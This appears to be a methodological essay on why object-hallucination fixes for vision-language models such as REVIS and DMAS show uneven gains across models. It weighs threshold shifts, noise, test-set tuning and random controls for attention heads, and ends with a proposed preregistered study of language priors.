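The number of invented objects roughly doubles in every model, including the one that seems to improve. In general, a push of size *p* towards "Yes" raises accuracy only if the threshold was more than *p*/2 above the best point. Yin, Si and Wang found much the same pattern for contrastive decoding when they compared question sets within a single model. A jailbreak defence that only causes a safety shift could also look uneven if some models start out refusing too little and others too much.

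Real margins may not follow these curves. If they don't, researchers who have the margins can compare the two error rates at every threshold instead of relying on d′.

### Other reasons for uneven gains

A threshold shift would give the causal story no support. Other explanations of uneven gains are kinder to it, and each predicts something that researchers can check:

| Why the gains differ | What becomes of the causal story | What researchers should find |
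|---|---|---|
| The cause is stronger in some models | It holds only for those models | Gains follow the strength of the factor, measured beforehand |
| The method does not reach the factor in some models | It may still be right | The factor stays the same where the gain is missing |
| The settings were tuned on one model | It may still be right | New settings, chosen on separate questions, bring the gain back |
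| Some models have little room to improve | It may still be right | The gain returns on harder questions or with a finer measure |
| The differences are noise | It gains and loses nothing | The pattern changes with new questions |
| Several causes are at work | The factor is one cause among several | The method corrects some kinds of error and leaves others |
| The method shifts the threshold | It gets no support | One error rate falls, the other rises, and d′ stays about the same |

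Researchers can easily pick the most convenient of these explanations after seeing the results. When shifting attention brought almost no gain on Qwen2-VL, Chan and colleagues suggested that the model already allocates its attention efficiently. They may be right, but a method that failed to affect the relevant part of the model would have produced the same result.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, show that an edit's effect can depend heavily on the layer where it is made. They altered what the image contributes at one layer after another in six vision-language models, keeping the edit equally strong at every depth. Each model had a layer after which the edit had little effect on the answer. The average effect was 14 to 26 times as large before this boundary as after it. Their definition of the boundary partly guarantees a large ratio, because they placed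 it where the effect stays below about a tenth of its peak. But they chose the boundary on 48 questions and measured the ratio on 72 others, so the drop itself is real. An edit at a fixed layer might come before the boundary in one model and after it in another. It would then fail in the second model whatever the cause of that model's errors.

A method's settings can matter as much as its choice of layers. Chan and colleagues argue that methods for raising image attention often rely on arbitrary coefficients that may not carry over to other models. For example, PAI worked well on Shikra at a strength of 0.6, but the same strength removed much of the correct content from LLaVA-1.5's captions.

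Noise is probably a common cause of uneven gains across models. If a method corrects *b* answers and spoils *s*, the standard error of the net gain is roughly √(b + s) answers. In Shin's test of subtraction without the image, the method corrected 38 answers and spoiled 16. The net gain of 22 is three times the standard error of 7.3, so it is unlikely to be chance. Comparing two models takes more data. Suppose one model gains 3 points and another gains none, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first gain is significant by the usual standard, but the 3-point difference between the models has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1, so it could easily be chance.

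A method can also look unreliable because the failure it targets has several causes. If a model can pick up a bias from either pretraining or fine-tuning, as with the toxicity classifiers studied by Steed and colleagues, cleaning the pretrained model will help only where the fine-tuning data do not teach the same bias.

### When every model improves

Consistent gains are also weaker evidence than they look. If a method were useless and each result were a coin flip, a test on three models would show gains on all three one time in eight. If eighty research groups each ran such a test, about ten would see gains on all three models, and those ten would be the most likely to publish.

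Tuning the settings for each model makes a useless method much more likely to beat the baseline on all three. If each of ten settings has an independent 50 per cent chance of beating the baseline on a given model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The chance of finding such a setting for all three models is 99.7 per cent. Results from neighbouring settings are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above the one in eight expected without tuning. Choosing the settings on questions that are not used in the final comparison removes this advantage.

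Two recent papers report gains on many models, including newer ones. The first, *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), argues that language priors suppress visual information inside the model. Its method computes a direction in the activations that separates runs with an image from runs without one, then removes the part that lies along a "language prior" direction, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from word vectors. It adds what remains at a single layer whenever the activations seem to be drifting away from the image.

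On POPE, accuracy rose for five of the six models with published recall. Accuracy and recall together determine the other error rate, and hence d′. These figures are averages over the three sets of questions, in per cent except for d′, which is therefore approximate:

| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects missed | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6 → 86.7 | 7.2 → 10.0 | 21.7 → 16.7 | 2.25 → 2.25 |
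| LLaVA-NeXT | 88.5 → 89.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 18.8 → 15.9 | 2.61 → 2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.2 → 90.0 | 3.4 → 6.4 | 20.2 → 13.6 | 2.66 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.1 → 89.5 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 15.0 → 14.3 | 2.52 → 2.56 |
| InternVL3 | 90.5 → 90.2 | 9.9 → 11.7 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 2.63 → 2.61 |
| InternVL3.5 | 88.1 → 88.8 | 16.2 → 11.9 | 7.5 → 10.5 | 2.43 → 2.43 |

The implied d′ hardly moved in any of the models, though a method that restored suppressed visual information should have raised it. REVIS mostly changed the balance between missed and invented objects. Accuracy rose most on Qwen2.5-VL, which had missed six times as many objects as it invented, and fell on InternVL3, whose errors were already balanced. A shift in the threshold for answering "Yes" accounts for that fall without the ceiling on the model's ability that Wu and colleagues propose. The shift can also go towards "No", since REVIS made InternVL3.5,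 which had said "Yes" too often, more cautious.

The evidence for REVIS is stronger on captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell on all seven models tested, which would happen only once in 128 trials if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model. On LLaVA-1.5 it fell from 54 to 30 per cent, a drop too large to be chance, although the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, also fell from 35.9 to 33.5. On the other six models the share fell by 2 to 7 points, and with only 100 images per model, any one of those drops could be chance.

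The choice of settings probably inflates the reported improvement for Qwen2.5-VL. Without REVIS, 31 per cent of its captions contained a hallucinated object. With REVIS at six strengths from 1.0 to 2.0, 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29 per cent did. All six are improvements, which is evidence of a real effect. But the reported result uses the strength that gave 25 per cent, and the strengths on either side of it gave 29 and 30. The average improvement across the six was about 3 points, half the reported one.

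The other method is DMAS, from *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It adds two kinds of vector to selected attention heads, one from comparing true with false answers to similar questions and the other from comparing clean with noisy images. Its best-known result is a gain of 94.66 points for LLaVA-1.5 on four parts of MME, where the maximum score is 800. That result compares DMAS using greedy decoding with a weaker baseline of 565.33. When both use greedy decoding, the gain is 55 points, so about two fifths of the reported gain came from the weaker baseline.

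Four other models also improved on their greedy-decoding baselines with DMAS. Qwen2.5-VL gained 20 points, InternVL3 and Mantis 15 each, and Idefics3 about 13. Their rates of hallucinated captions also fell, by 2 to 10 points. These models had less room to improve than LLaVA-1.5, which explains part of the difference in gains, but not all of it. LLaVA-1.5 gained 28 per cent of the points still available to it and Qwen2.5-VL gained 20 per cent, but Mantis and Idefics3 gained only about 10 per cent.

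The MME gains on the newer models also rest on very few answers. Each of the four parts has 30 images with two questions each, and a model earns extra points for getting both questions about an image right. A newly correct answer that completes a pair adds 5 points, so three such answers out of 240 add 15 points. Yin, Chen and colleagues searched 726 combinations of settings, with 11 strengths for each of two vectors and six numbers of heads. If they used the test questions for that search, they would have needed no special insight into hallucination to find three more right answers. The caption results are harder to explain this way because they cover 500 images.

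### Four methods in conversation

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested mitigation methods in a setting closer to ordinary use. A language model acting as examiner generates a situation, such as looking for a parking space, and then questions the tested model about an image over several turns. Some questions build on earlier answers, and some assume something false, such as "What is the man eating with?" when there is no man. An automatic grader compares the claims in the tested model's answers with a list of the objects, attributes and relations in the image.

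Only one of four mitigation methods consistently reduced hallucinations: RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback from other models. The other three did about as well as the unmodified models or worse. Li and colleagues conclude that gains on single-turn benchmarks mostly don't carry over to conversation.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of the methods from those of the models, because each method ran on only one model. RLAIF-V and OPERA, a decoding method, ran on LLaVA-1.5, while REVERSE and Sentinel each ran on a different size of Qwen2.5-VL. RLAIF-V may be the better method, or REVERSE and Sentinel might have helped LLaVA-1.5 and RLAIF-V might have failed on Qwen. Only the contrast between RLAIF-V and OPERA holds the model constant. Running all four methods on the same three models would require twelve comparisons and could show whether the method, the model or the combination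 matters.

Whether OPERA appears to reduce hallucinations may depend more on the measure used than on the number of conversational turns. Human annotators found hallucinations in 38.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's sentences in conversation without OPERA and 48.9 per cent with it. In single captions the gap was wider, at 18.3 and 44.7 per cent. But Huang and colleagues report that OPERA lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8 to 44.8 per cent. Their measure, CHAIR, leaves out wrong attributes, relations and numbers, which the annotators also counted.

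### Measuring the factor and predicting the gain

The obvious way to find out whether a cause is stronger in some models is to measure it before intervening. A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows what this can reveal. They compared rival claims about a picture, for example that a bus is yellow or that it is red. For each claim they took the margin with the image and subtracted the margin after replacing the image's internal representation with an average one. This is contrastive decoding in its plainest form, and its effect on the comparison is

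new lead of the right claim = old lead − lead without image detail

If the model favours "red" when it cannot see the bus, the subtraction helps "yellow". If it already favours "yellow", the subtraction takes away support for the right answer. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | All attribute questions | Preference without image detail was wrong | Subtraction only where calibration supported it |
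|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −0.42 | +13.44 | +1.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −4.92 | +7.68 | +1.81 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −0.33 | +17.81 | +1.67 |

The subset shows that subtraction helps with some questions and harms others. These effects nearly cancel in two of the models, so the overall results alone might make language priors seem irrelevant. The large gains in the subset are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because the formula guarantees that they cannot be negative. When the preference without image detail is wrong, subtracting it always moves the comparison towards the right claim, so only the size of the gain was in doubt. Zhou and colleagues also caution that this preference may include image information that survived the averaging, so it may not be a pure language prior.

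The last column shows results from a rule that keeps the original answer unless subtraction helped with that type of question on other images. Each image was scored with a rule chosen without using that image. The rule turned losses into small gains on all three models, so its success on calibration images predicted its success on new ones. Because that prediction relied on past performance, it did not test the causal explanation. To do that, researchers would have to predict each model's gain from the strength of the factor alone and record the prediction before running the method.

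### Varying the dose

If a factor causes a failure, the frequency of the failure should rise and fall with that factor. Yin, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of their vectors in an older Qwen model. Negative strengths, which push the activations in the opposite direction, lowered the F1 score on POPE. Moderate positive strengths raised it, and very large ones made it collapse.

This shows that the gain depends on the direction of the vectors and would not follow from just any disturbance. But a threshold shift gives a curve of the same shape. In the worked example, the model with a threshold of 0.5 scores 73.9 per cent after a push of 0.5 towards "No", 81.2 per cent with no push, 84.1 per cent after a push of 0.5 towards "Yes", and 81.2 per cent again after a push of 1 towards "Yes". A plot of d′ against the dose would show whether the gain is a threshold shift, since d′ would then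 stay flat. A plot of the factor against the dose would show whether the method changes it.

### Setting rivals against each other

The biophysicist John Platt turned Chamberlin's advice about multiple hypotheses into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (*Science*, 1964). In his procedure, a researcher writes down several rival hypotheses, looks for an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that survive. Platt thought fields that worked this way advanced faster than others.

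Most comparisons of mitigation methods do not test a case where competing explanations predict different results. If subtracting language priors improves a model's score, the gain could come from removing those priors or simply from pushing the model towards "Yes", and another such gain would not show which. Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a constant push towards "Yes". This can separate the two explanations, because only the language-prior hypothesis predicts that the constant push will do worse.

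Platt's procedure suits mutually exclusive hypotheses. But a model can have both a strong prior and a badly placed threshold, and estimating how much each contributes to its failures takes more data than ruling one out.

### Random controls for attention heads

A sham control has to be fair, and one may not be enough. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined the practice of ranking attention heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image and treating the top ones as the model's visual heads. They produced 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by varying the wording of the question, the source of the images and the tokens at which they measured attention.

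Their steering test used grids of four photographs. They forced a set of heads to attend to one photograph and measured how much more probable the right answer was when that photograph was the correct one than when it was a wrong one. For each discovered set, they also tested 20 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. None of the 12 discovered sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. Individual random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84, while the discovered sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17.

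Two earlier studies of such heads each used a single random set for comparison. With a range that wide, a discovered set looks special if the random set happens to perform poorly and useless if it happens to perform well. If researchers draw one random set per model, the method could seem to work on some models and fail on others just because of the draws.

A masking test, which stopped the heads from attending to the image, gave a much clearer result. The score was the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop with an unrelated image. Two sets of heads, found from attention at the words of a request such as "Find the truck", scored 0.116 and 0.126. The averages for 250 random sets were 0.002 and −0.001, 17 to 19 standard deviations lower. The 100 heads with the most attention to images in general scored −0.002, so a head can attend heavily to the image without being necessary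 for this task.

The steering test may have failed because the steering was too strong. It used the standard strength from earlier work, which adds 10,000 to some attention scores and subtracts it from others, so the chosen photograph gets nearly all of a head's image attention. A pilot suggested that several of the discovered sets do differ from random ones at lower strengths.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2, a small text model with 144 attention heads, on repeating the fourth word of a sequence after seeing the first three again. Huang switched off each head in turn, chose the five that mattered most on half of the examples, and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of these five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for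 random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the effect of the chosen five.

That shows the five heads matter for the task, but they might matter for every task. Huang therefore compared their effect on copying with their effect on simple sums. The chosen heads were somewhat more important for copying, by a margin that random heads would match about 8 per cent of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun planned in advance, the margin was smaller, and random heads would match it 27 per cent of the time. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the heads passed this test (p = 0.001). The heads may be more specialised in that model, but two models and one comparison task are too few to tell.

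Huang also found two faults that could produce uneven results on their own. First, GPT-2 got none of the sums right, so no intervention could lower its accuracy on them, although its probabilities still showed an effect. Second, an existing program for switching off heads did so after the model had mixed their outputs, so it removed part of every head instead of one whole head. The five heads that ranked as most important using this program included none of the correct five. A method with that fault could fail on one model and succeed on another for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it.

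### A study of language priors in eight models

A study could combine these tests to determine whether language priors are the main reason for object hallucination. It might use two sizes of model from each of four families, so that a quirk of one family would stand out. The models would answer 6,000 yes/no questions about photographs from outside COCO, with human-checked labels. Half the questions would be about objects that are in the photograph. The questions would be split into a calibration set of 2,000 and a test set of 4,000, with all questions about the same photograph in the same set.

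The researchers would start by measuring each model's margin for every question without the image. The average of these margins is a general lean towards "Yes" or "No", which belongs to the threshold. What remains after subtracting the average is the prior for the particular object:

object prior = margin without the image − average margin without the image

The researchers would then vary the prior. Before the question, they would add a general sentence that makes the object more or less expected, such as "Most kitchens have a toaster" or "Few kitchens have a toaster", in several strengths. Sentences of the same form about an unrelated object would serve as the sham control. Runs without the image would show how far each sentence moves the prior. If the effects of the prior and the image add, as Vankadaru and DuTell found they mostly do, these measurements should predict which answers will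 change in each model when the image is included. The researchers would publish their predictions for all eight models before running the test.

A second part would test a remedy by subtracting a multiple of the object prior from the margin with the image. Because object priors average zero, the subtraction would not push answers towards "Yes" or "No" overall. One sham would give each question the prior of another question picked at random, which keeps the size and spread of the corrections but breaks their connection with the object. A thousand of these reshufflings would need almost no compute, because they only involve arithmetic on stored margins. Another sham would shift all of a model's margins by a constant chosen on the calibration questions. All versions would use greedy decoding, and the report would give both error rates, d′, and the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers at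 each of five doses.

If the remedy changes 200 of the 4,000 test answers (5 per cent), the standard error is √200 / 4,000, or about 0.35 points, for one model's gain and 0.5 points for the difference between two models' gains. The study could therefore detect a difference of a little over one point, which is smaller than many of the gains reported for single models.

The results would support the language-prior explanation if gains varied across models as predicted and the real priors beat nearly all the reshuffled ones. The share of errors that disappeared would then indicate whether the prior is the main cause or a minor one. If the constant push did as well as the real priors, the threshold would be the better explanation. If models with weak priors improved as much as those with strong ones, something else in the method would be causing the gains. If the sentences failed to move a model's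 prior, the study could not show whether the explanation holds for that model, regardless of how its accuracy changed.
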